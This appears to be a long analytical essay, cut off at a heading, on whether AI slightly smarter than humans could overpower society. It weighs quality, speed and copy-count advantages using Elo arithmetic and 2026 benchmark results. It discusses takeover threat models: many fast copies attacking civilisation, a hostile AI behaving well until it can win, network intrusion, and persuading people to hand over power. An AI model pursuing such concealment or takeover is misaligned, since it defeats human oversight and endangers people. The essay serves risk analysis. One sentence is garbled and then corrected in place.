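# Are AI systems only slightly smarter than humans dangerous? How to judge where the danger begins

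## The claim, and what "slightly smarter" means

Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". An AI only a little better than the best people would probably come first, and researchers disagree about whether it would be dangerous. Some expect it to be about as manageable as a brilliant colleague, while others think it could already defeat humanity. The answer determines which AI systems need special precautions and how early they must be ready.

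"Human level" here means the ability to do what a skilled individual can do. An organisation can do far more than any of its members, and a civilisation can do even more, so an AI can pass human level and remain well short of both. A "modest lead" is an advantage over the best individual humans that is no larger than the differences between one person and another.

### The claim and the case against it

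The claim rests on a comparison with people. The cleverest person alive is no threat to civilisation. Very clever people occasionally transform a science, but nobody overpowers a modern state just by thinking harder than its citizens. Anyone who tried would face billions of other people with armies, police and a shared stock of knowledge. A machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest person starts from the same position or a worse one, because it has no legal rights or bank account and runs on computers that its owners can switch off.

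Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gave the reasoning for this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) ("x-risk" means existential risk). Grace argues that humans get most of their power from coordination and from knowledge shared and accumulated over generations. A mind slightly better than one human's therefore contributes slightly more than one human does. It might outdo every living genius and still contribute less than society as a whole.

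People who hold the claim usually add that if weaker systems come first and can do only limited damage, developers will have time to study them, learn how they fail and fix their methods before anything stronger arrives. Safety work could then proceed by trial and error, as most engineering does.

The reassuring conclusion holds only if a modest lead is both harmless and long, and it could be one without the other. It might be harmless but last three weeks, in which case nobody would learn much from it, or it might last for decades and be dangerous from the first day.

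The opposing view holds that comparing an AI with one person is a mistake, because an AI is software and whoever has the computers to train it can run many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies for the first human-level system. On this view, the AIs should be compared to a large, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, all trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. That population would be a serious problem for the rest of the world even if none of its members were cleverer than a clever human.

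The same side doubts that there would be time to learn. A system that is good at intellectual work in general is also good at AI research, so a small lead may help to produce a larger one. Good behaviour during the quiet period may also be poor evidence that a system is safe. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks on their government and wait until they see a chance to win together. An AI with hostile aims and some understanding of its situation would have the same reason to wait, and developers who studied it in the meantime would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

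AI systems slightly smarter than humans might also cause disaster without being numerous or becoming more capable. Grace, outlining the case for danger before criticising it, includes the possibility that minds only slightly better than the best human ones could come up with highly destructive ideas. We can't rule this out from what clever people have done so far, since by hypothesis none of them has reached those ideas.

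If the claim is right, a company can release a slightly superhuman system after ordinary product testing and save its strictest security for later models. If the opposing view is right, strict security has to be working before many copies of the first human-level system are running, and perhaps before anyone is sure that the system is at human level. Precautions taken too early hold back useful medicine and science, but if they are taken too late they may not help at all.

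### Where the dispute comes from

The older literature tied the danger to vast superiority. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise pictured an AI with abilities far outside the human range, able to hack into software across the world, manipulate people's psychology and invent weapons that overpower armies. A modest lead appears in this tradition mainly as a stage that AI passes through. (Good's argument arguably needs less than Good assumed. A machine only has to be better than its designers at designing machines, and a small lead in that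 one field might do.)

In 2022, two essays focused on AI systems with only a modest lead over humans. Karnofsky argued that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. Grace published a list of gaps in the standard case for existential risk and defined "superhuman" as only "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", so the two essays are about nearly the same kind of system. Their conclusions are closer than their titles suggest because Grace's is hedged. Grace offers reasons to expect AI systems of around human ability "to not destroy the world immediately" and to gather power less easily than people imagine. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, the abilities Grace identifies as the source of human power.

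Karnofsky asks only whether an attack by AI systems would succeed, leaving aside whether they would ever want to attack anyone. The question here is likewise what an AI could do if its aims conflicted with ours. Whether its aims would conflict is a separate question, and much of Grace's list is about that, including whether AI systems will pursue goals at all and how bad slightly wrong goals would be. It is useful to consider capability separately because a system's intentions matter a great deal if it could do great harm, but nobody needs to prove they are good if it could not do such harm even by trying.

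### Three ways to be ahead

"Smarter" can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, in the words of the EA Forum's entry on the term, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

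Bostrom's definitions describe enormous leads, but the same three dimensions apply to leads of any size. Here, "quality advantage" means thinking better, "speed advantage" means thinking faster, and "collective advantage" means having more minds at work.

Which form helps depends on the task. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one, because each has to go through much the same steps. More minds help when a task splits into parts that can be done at the same time, though coordinating those parts takes time and effort. Large organisations are often slower to respond to anything new than the people in them. It isn't obvious that either speed or numbers would supply an idea that no mind of that kind would ever have. Bostrom did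 think that each form could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind has time to invent a better one.

Much of the disagreement about slightly smarter machines comes from confusing advantages in quality, speed and collective ability. In ordinary speech, "slightly smarter" refers to quality. But a machine with a small quality advantage can also have huge speed and collective advantages, so the claim's conclusion about the machine can be false even if its premises about a slightly smarter person are all true.

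### Putting a number on a small lead

Speed and copies are easy to count. For quality, the most convenient scale is the Elo rating, which chess players use to express playing strength. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points (a draw counts as half) is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

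For a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%.

| Lead in points | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 91% |

Every 400 points of Elo rating lead multiply the stronger side's odds by ten. A 200-point lead gives odds of a little over three to one, so the stronger side is clearly superior, but the weaker side still scores about a quarter of the available game points.

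To apply the scale outside games, we can imagine judges who compare two legal briefs or two experimental designs without knowing who wrote them, and who prefer the AI's work 76 times in 100. The rating would measure how often the AI's work wins, but it would not measure how much better that work is. Judges might prefer the AI's brief three times out of four even if it is only trivially better each time.

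How much a given lead helps also depends on how many contests there are and how many each side needs to win. Suppose an AI with a small lead wins 76% of contests, each independent and with no draws. It would win a best-of-five match about 91% of the time. But if it had to get past human guards five times, and a single failure would expose it, it would succeed only about 25% of the time (0.76⁵).

### How wide is the human range?

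A modest lead is, by definition, within the range by which people differ, so the width of that range determines how large a modest lead can be. It also affects how long AI will take to go from ordinary human ability to surpassing the most able people. The forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* describes the stakes as the time between AI that matters to the economy and AI that endangers human existence, during which people could still improve their safety methods step by step.

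Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, drew a well-known diagram that shows human intelligence as a narrow range. On a scale that starts with simple animals on the left, the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, with a lot of empty space to their right. He argues that human brains differ very little from one another compared with brains of different species, so the gap between a dull person and a genius must be small on this scale, and an AI that reaches the first will soon pass the second.

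The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses two invented scales to show how the time AI takes to pass the smartest humans depends on how widely human intelligence is spread. On both scales, AI gains two points a year. The first scale puts the village idiot at 60, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. AI then needs fifty years to get from average to Einstein, and throughout that time some people are still smarter than the machines and can test them as equals. The second scale, which follows evolution more closely, puts the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. AI now gets from average to Einstein in one year, and five years later it is as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot.

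AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* responds to the drawing with measurements. In chess, human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. By the formula above, a gap of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to one. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. They gained about 37 points a year on average, so a 200-point gain took more than five years. Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Checkers programs took about forty years to go from challenging a respectable amateur to beating the second-highest-rated player in history. The range looks wide in working life too. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones.

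How fast Go programs seem to have overtaken humans depends on when one starts measuring. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that they went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating a world champion within six months. This followed two decades of fairly steady improvement that few people outside the field were watching.

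Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, answers the argument from similar brains with an analogy. In a yard of rocket cars that all look alike, some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars have a broken part, such as a fuel tank, but they already contain nearly all the design work a fast car needs, so an afternoon of tinkering fixes them. A home-made car has none of that design work, so its builder would be wrong to expect that once it can crawl, it will soon go fast. Similarly, if much of the variation between people comes from harmful mutations, a less able brain is a damaged copy of a good design, and its likeness to Einstein's brain is little evidence of how hard either is to build.

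This seems to me-free reasoning enough to defeat the biological argument for a narrow range, though it does not establish a wide one.

[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read: "Grace's reply is enough to defeat the biological argument for a narrow range, though it does not establish a wide one."]

These measurements have limits. AI Impacts points out that its best examples are board games. It also notes that people would differ widely in ability whether or not intelligence is hard to engineer, so the wide human range is weak evidence about how fast AI will improve. The forty years in chess reflect how fast human programmers improved chess programs, and AI systems that do part of the research might go faster. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range.

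A wide range of human ability suggests more time, but it is also less reassuring because it allows a "modest" lead to be large. If people's chess ratings differ by 2,000 points, an AI could be rated 1,000 points above the champion and still have a lead within the range of human differences. It would lose only about one game point in 300 to the champion. Anyone who calls a slightly smarter AI safe therefore has to say how much smarter they mean.

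### The uneven profile of AI in late 2026

Describing an AI as "slightly above" people suggests that people and AIs can all be ranked on a single scale. One problem, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, is that a program that beats every human at one thing still ranks below us because it can do so few things. Current systems are much broader, but a single scale still describes them poorly. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics that had defeated the best specialists, yet they fall short of an ordinary employee at other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

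AI models are also weak at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, chosen because the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

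That gap is only suggestive. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, and the models' answers are judged against expert opinion, which may be wrong about which proposals would have worked. One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used results as the standard and got a different answer. It tests models on eight problems in AI research. The model proposes experiments and interprets their outcomes, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the baseline score in less than half the computing time, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval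 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

The two findings are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, while the researchers in *TASTE* judged proposals before anyone had run an experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the finding in *TASTE*. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, and in blind review, experts marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success. So AI may already be better than humans at steering a line of experiments but still worse at choosing which line to start.

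Weak spots can also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player must work out by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, R&D World reported. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. With the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

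The human baseline in those games comes from about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, so we know the model did better than ordinary people but not how it compares with the best. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules. Even so, AI went from nearly nothing to better than the median person in six months, a much faster pace than the forty years of progress in chess.

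Because AI's abilities are uneven, it may never be only slightly smarter than people in every skill at once. By the time a system has a modest lead in its worst skill, it will probably be far ahead in its best ones. A company that waits for a small lead in every skill before taking precautions may act only after one of the larger leads has become dangerous.

### The example system

Arguments about "a slightly smarter AI" go more easily with a definite machine in view. The example system has these properties by stipulation, and they are not a forecast:

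- **Quality:** it is 200 Elo points above the best human expert at each kind of remote work, meaning anything that a person can do through a computer. In a blind comparison, its work beats the expert's 76% of the time.
- **Speed:** it thinks ten times as fast as a human. It gets through eight hours of thought in 48 minutes.
- **Numbers:** one million copies run at once, far fewer than Karnofsky's estimate.

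Its aims conflict with ours, also by stipulation. It has no body, and it starts with no property or legal standing.

The even lead of 200 points is a simplification, since current AI is much better at some things than others, but it keeps the quality advantage small, at a tenth of the distance between a beginner and a world champion at chess. The other two advantages are large. A million copies at ten times human speed do as much thinking in a year as ten million people thinking without a break. Readers who want to consider the machine in the original claim can assume one copy running at human speed, which leaves a single colleague who is somewhat better than the best expert at everything.

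Judging whether the example system is dangerous takes seven steps:

1. How much power does extra intelligence bring?
2. How far do money, weapons, legal authority and other human resources offset it?
3. What do a million fast copies add, and how well can they work together?
4. Does a lead of 200 points stay at 200?
5. How does the comparison change when the people on the other side use AI too?
6. When would the system gain by acting against people, given that it could wait or cooperate?
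7. At what level of capability should special precautions begin?

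## Judging how much power extra intelligence brings

One copy of the example system, running at human speed, would be a little better than the best lawyer, programmer or strategist anyone could hire over the internet. That may not make it powerful, since the best human lawyers, programmers and strategists don't run the world. Two essays from 2022 argue that being somewhat cleverer than these people would not bring much more power: Grace's list of counterarguments, and *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman.

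### Why clever people are not especially powerful

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of other people, who shared their discoveries and accumulated them over generations. On this account, human-level intelligence would achieve only "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes" without a society.

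An AI twice as smart as any person would therefore not have technology twice as good. At best it could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By this reckoning, people who expect a slightly superhuman machine to invent better weapons than a whole society can are overestimating it by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

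That factor is too large as a measure of thinking, because many of those hundred thousand people built and ran factories. An AI would need much less than a hundred thousand people's worth of thought to match the project's designers, but it would still need the factories.

Grace also considers how much intelligence helps people within one society. People with an IQ of 130 (roughly the top 2%) earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than their voters on average, and Grace writes that Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and Grace knows of no reason why intelligence should outweigh them in the long run.

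People can earn far less than their work is worth to others. A chemist who discovers a fertiliser that feeds millions may draw an ordinary salary. So the earnings figures are fair evidence that a clever AI would not quickly become rich by selling its labour, but weaker evidence about what it could do with a discovery it kept to itself.

Grace's other doubt concerns headroom, or how far performance at a task can rise above the best human performance. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, even a perfect designer could improve them by only about 5%. Some hard tasks also have little headroom. An AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors in the starting data grow until they swamp the forecast. Headroom is greater where thinking time limits performance, or where human methods are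 inefficient, as they were in arithmetic before calculators. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall.

Competitive tasks are different because success depends on being better than the opponent. A win at chess is worth only one point, but a better player can keep beating weaker ones however strong those players become in absolute terms. If an AI's aims conflict with ours, the outcome depends on who wins, so it is not very reassuring that there is little room to improve on humans at making forks or forecasting rain.

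### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman assume, for the sake of argument, an AI far superior to all humans across many fields, which is more than the example system has. They still doubt that it would be much better than people at strategy. They argue that gaining control of a country or a large market takes years and depends on what thousands of other people do, which is hard for anyone to predict. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule of thumb at predicting the next few days, but the two do about equally well at predicting the next ten years, so extra intelligence no longer helps.

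A simple model of chaos makes the point with numbers. Suppose that a forecaster starts with an error *e* in what they know about the present, that the error doubles every month, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts for

useful months = log₂(*E* / *e*)

A forecaster who knows everything ten times more precisely gains log₂(10), or about 3.3 months. Knowing everything a hundred times more precisely gains 6.6 months. Each large improvement in knowledge adds only a few more months of foresight. (Barak and Edelman don't claim that human affairs are chaotic in the full mathematical sense, only that small differences at the start have large effects later.)

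The argument works against elaborate "three-dimensional chess" plans, in which each step depends on correctly predicting the result of the one before. Critics replied that good plans are often simpler. More money, more computers and better technology are useful in almost any future, so an AI could pursue them without predicting much. That is true, but humans can follow the same plan, and many do.

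A better reply is that an AI with no advantage in ten-year plans could instead choose a plan that takes a week, such as breaking into computer networks, and revise it each morning. A chaotic world limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but whoever predicts the next few days slightly better has that advantage again every few days. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a scheme spread over decades, but a much weaker reason to doubt a quick one.

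### What the Swedish figures can show

Barak and Edelman support the argument with figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance exams, which tested men's cognitive ability. They compare the men's average scores with their later occupations and pay.

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings, in thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
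| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The average head of a large firm scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%, yet the heads of firms earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman conclude that raw ability matters less for long-range decisions than for medicine, law or engineering. If ability were the key to leading a company or a country, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

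That expectation is too demanding, because firms choose leaders for many qualities at once. If each large firm hires the one person in a thousand best suited to the job overall, and suitability follows a bell curve, these leaders average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. Their intelligence averages 3.37 times the correlation between intelligence and suitability. A correlation of 0.25 gives 0.84 standard deviations, almost exactly the Swedish result. To reach three standard deviations, the correlation would have to be about 0.9, which would leave almost no role for energy, contacts, judgement of character or luck.

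So the data are consistent with intelligence helping every head of a firm but explaining only about 6% of the differences in suitability (0.25²). This still supports Barak and Edelman, because a candidate four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in everything else would be only one standard deviation above the mean in suitability, far behind the people who get the job.

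The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, so doctors would have high scores even if their daily work didn't need them. Among heads of firms, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85, as we would expect if ability helped with long-range decisions and larger firms could afford to hire more able people. High pay at the top is also consistent with good judgement being very valuable there, since a slightly better decision is worth more in a firm with ten thousand employees than in one with ten.

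None of this reduces the example system's lead, which is measured in results, not test scores. By assumption, judges prefer its business plans to the best human strategist's 76% of the time, whatever mix of intelligence and other qualities that takes. The Swedish figures count against a different prediction, that an AI with a very high IQ would automatically be good at running things.

### Where the best individual sets the limit

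All of this evidence comes from people, so it would be nearly useless for judging a superintelligence. It is more relevant to an AI with a modest lead, because that lead is no larger than the gaps between people, and those gaps don't bring much power. But a gap above the best person can be worth more than an equal gap lower down. An AI that outdoes the best person alive does something nobody could do before, whereas society usually gains little when a clever person outdoes an average one, because other clever people could have done the same work.

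Grace recognises this exception in a note, using mathematics as the example. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, then society can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one is only mildly better than the best human, but it has surpassed all of human society.

How much the exception matters depends on why people fail. We can treat a problem as an opponent with an Elo rating and suppose that the best human experts each have a 1% chance of solving it in one serious attempt. An AI rated 200 points above them has 3.16 times their odds, so its chance is about 3.1%. If a hundred such experts try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In this case the community is still well ahead of a single copy of the AI, which would need 32 independent attempts to do as well.

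But experts trained in the same way may all fail for the same reason. The solution may combine two fields that nobody knows equally well, or take more steps than a person can keep track of. In such cases, a hundred experts do little better than one, and an AI without that weakness outperforms them all.

### What AI mathematics shows

Results in mathematics provided a test of this exception in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, all by AI systems or people with heavy AI help. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers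 and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of those. The average result took three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

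These results could come from a modest lead over top specialists. If a serious attempt by a top specialist had a 1% chance of solving one of the 4,000 problems, the model's 6% success rate implies a lead of a little over 300 Elo points. If the chance was 0.1%, the lead would be about 700. Nobody knows the specialist's true chance, and it is hard to say how many attempts the model made in its three hours or how many of the problems specialists had ever worked on seriously. But both estimates are well below the 2,000 points that separate the best human chess players from beginners.

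Some of the proofs seem to reflect unusually wide reading more than alien genius. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with another kind of object. He found the trick, and two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Another proof was the first major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a result that Tim Santens had thought was "complete science fiction". According to Leech and colleagues, that paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This supports Grace's emphasis on shared knowledge, since the model relied on what mathematicians had written down. It also supports Grace's guess that AI systems would use that knowledge better than people do.

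Skill at finding counterexamples doesn't appear to explain most of AI's results. Fast search has an obvious advantage there, because one strange object can disprove a general statement, but only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

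So in at least one field, a lead over the best individuals has become a lead over everyone, as Grace's exception implies, but it has not obviously brought power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects some of the ideas to have practical value eventually, once people understand them. OpenAI also published the results, so they became part of shared human knowledge and the model itself gained nothing from them. Grace expected this to happen to most of the intellectual work that AI systems do.

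Some discoveries give power more directly than others. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and someone who privately solved the right one could read other people's secrets at once with only a computer. A new bomb design, by contrast, can't be used without a factory and a supply of uranium. A small lead in intelligence is therefore most dangerous in fields where progress is limited by the ability of the best individual and a discovery takes few resources to use.

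### Short tasks and long ones since 2022

Barak and Edelman predicted that AI would be strongest at short-term work and would have much less of an advantage, if any, as a chief executive. They use "short-term" to mean work that people can judge on its own merits when it is finished, such as a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper. A company strategy is long-term because nobody can tell whether it was good until years later.

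Results since then mostly support them. Proofs are an extreme case of work that people can judge on its own merits, and 42% of the October results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. The tests of research ability described earlier show the same split, with AI better than experts at steering quick experiments but worse at judging untried proposals. In mathematics too, AI has been worse at choosing questions than at answering them. After an earlier set of results, Noam Brown of OpenAI cautioned that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge.

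The boundary has moved, though. Brown also said that the model had tried other major problems but had not solved them "yet". Within months the Riemann hypothesis had been solved. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay had objected that science also involves long-range plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody could tell that it would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed it. If AI systems learn to plan at that level, "short-term" will cover much of what people now call strategy.

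Barak and Edelman expected a lasting limit for a technical reason. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good outcomes. If each step has a 1% chance of ending in failure and the reward comes only at the end, an attempt at a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 steps, about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds, so the system almost never receives a reward to learn from.

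Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding partial progress, or by training on short tasks and hoping that the skill carries over to long ones. AI systems now write two-hundred-page proofs, but a mathematician or a computer can check each step as it is written. Nobody can check the third year of a ten-year business plan that way, so the problem has probably eased more for long proofs than for long strategies.

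### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of whether extra intelligence helps with strategy, because planning requires predicting what other people will do. Barak and Edelman expected forecasting skill to have a ceiling. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or "bots", on the same questions. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

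| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by about a quarter of a point per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had been clearly better.

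Other contests have had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), the forecaster de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew a judgement from the year before that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. On a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, AI had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters.

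The tie has two possible explanations. One is low headroom, meaning that professionals and bots are both close to the limit set by an unpredictable world and can't improve much further. Two good forecasters asked whether it will rain in three months would tie for the same reason, and would still tie in ten years. The other explanation is that the bots are still improving and will overtake the professionals. Chess programs reached the level of the world champion in 1997, and a tie that year would have been a poor guide to what followed, since no human can now compete with a program running on a laptop.

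The scores so far fit both explanations. They changed by only one point between spring and summer, which is well within the range of chance. If the bots are passing through human level, they should soon be clearly ahead, but if they have reached a ceiling, the score will stay near zero however much the models improve at other things.

There are some signs that forecasting can still improve. Wilson also ranked the forecasters individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Unless those four were lucky, the bots at least have not reached the limit of forecasting skill. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a forecasting company reports that its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder reports beating the stock market by 25%, and Alexander believes both founders.

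These stories are weak evidence that AI can see further ahead than the best people. The first result means multiplying the money by almost five every month, which nobody could do for long with large sums. It may also have more to do with speed than with foresight, since a bot that reads the news first can trade before prices change. And founders with spectacular results are more likely to talk about them at conferences than founders who lost their money. But the stories do suggest that a system with no special standing could acquire money without waiting for anyone to pay it a salary, which partly answers Grace's argument from earnings.

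### Persuasion and running a business

An AI that could talk people into things would need few resources of its own. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, and point out that being much smarter than a dog helps little when trying to get a bone away from it. Critics answered that a person is much better at this than another dog would be, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more. Extra intelligence may add little to the ability to change someone's mind by argument, especially when they have a strong interest in not being convinced, but it may add a good deal more to the ability to find out what they want and arrange a trade.

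Grace describes how the world might look if there were little headroom above human ability. Human behaviour would be hard to manipulate much beyond what people have already tried, and audiences would soon learn to resist better advertising. In another of Grace's scenarios, persuasive AI systems claim to be an oppressed minority, and there is a constant risk that listeners will willingly hand them power. Both could be true, since most people might resist most of the time while a few gave in. A few people with the right passwords would be enough to hand over power.

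It is hard to tell who is good at running a business. Barak and Edelman note that Steve Jobs had very different results at Apple and at NeXT, and that people still argue about whether Jack Welch succeeded at General Electric. An AI's small lead over humans would be even harder to see. If an AI's major strategic decisions turned out better than a rival's 76% of the time, an observer would need to see about fifteen of them to be reasonably sure that the AI was not just lucky. That would take about 75 years if such decisions came once every five years.

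An AI can't easily learn a skill when the results take years to arrive, and observers have trouble judging its skill for the same reason. The delay also makes a board of directors less likely to hand over a large company to an AI, because its record would be too short to mean much. Smaller businesses with quick sales give faster feedback, so an AI could become good at running an online shop long before anyone could tell whether it was good at running General Electric.

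### Scoring the example system

The score here is for one copy of the example system at human speed, since its numbers and its speed belong to later steps.

| Activity | What the lead brings | Power gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary professional work | Slightly better work than the best person's, for pay that goes to its owners | Little |
| Strategy over many years | Better plans, most of whose advantage disappears in unpredictable events | Little |
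| Plans lasting days or weeks | An advantage in 76% of contests, which it can use repeatedly | Some |
| Persuasion | Uncertain: perhaps little by argument, more by finding out what people want | Little to some |
| Research where many people's attempts add up | Three times the odds of one top expert, and less than a hundred experts together | Little |
| Research where all experts fail for the same reason | Results that no human can reach | Much, if they are cheap to use |

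Most of this supports the original claim. A single slightly smarter mind would be a valuable employee but, in most fields, a weak opponent for a whole society. The last row is the exception, and AI mathematics makes it hard to dismiss as merely theoretical. One copy with a 200-point lead would probably not find a discovery that is both dangerous and cheap to use in any given month, but we can't reliably estimate the odds because nobody knows how many such discoveries are just beyond the reach of the best people.

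## Weighing intelligence against resources

The example system starts with no money, body or legal standing, while people own the factories, the armies and the computers it runs on. Whether greater intelligence could make up for that depends on how large an advantage in resources offsets a given advantage in intelligence. Nobody can measure this for a conflict between people and an AI, so writers on the subject use evidence from other contests. The two cases they cite most often seem to support opposite conclusions. An amateur chess player with an extra queen can beat a program that would easily beat the world champion, but a few hundred Spaniards overthrew empires of millions in the sixteenth century.

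### Chess with pieces removed

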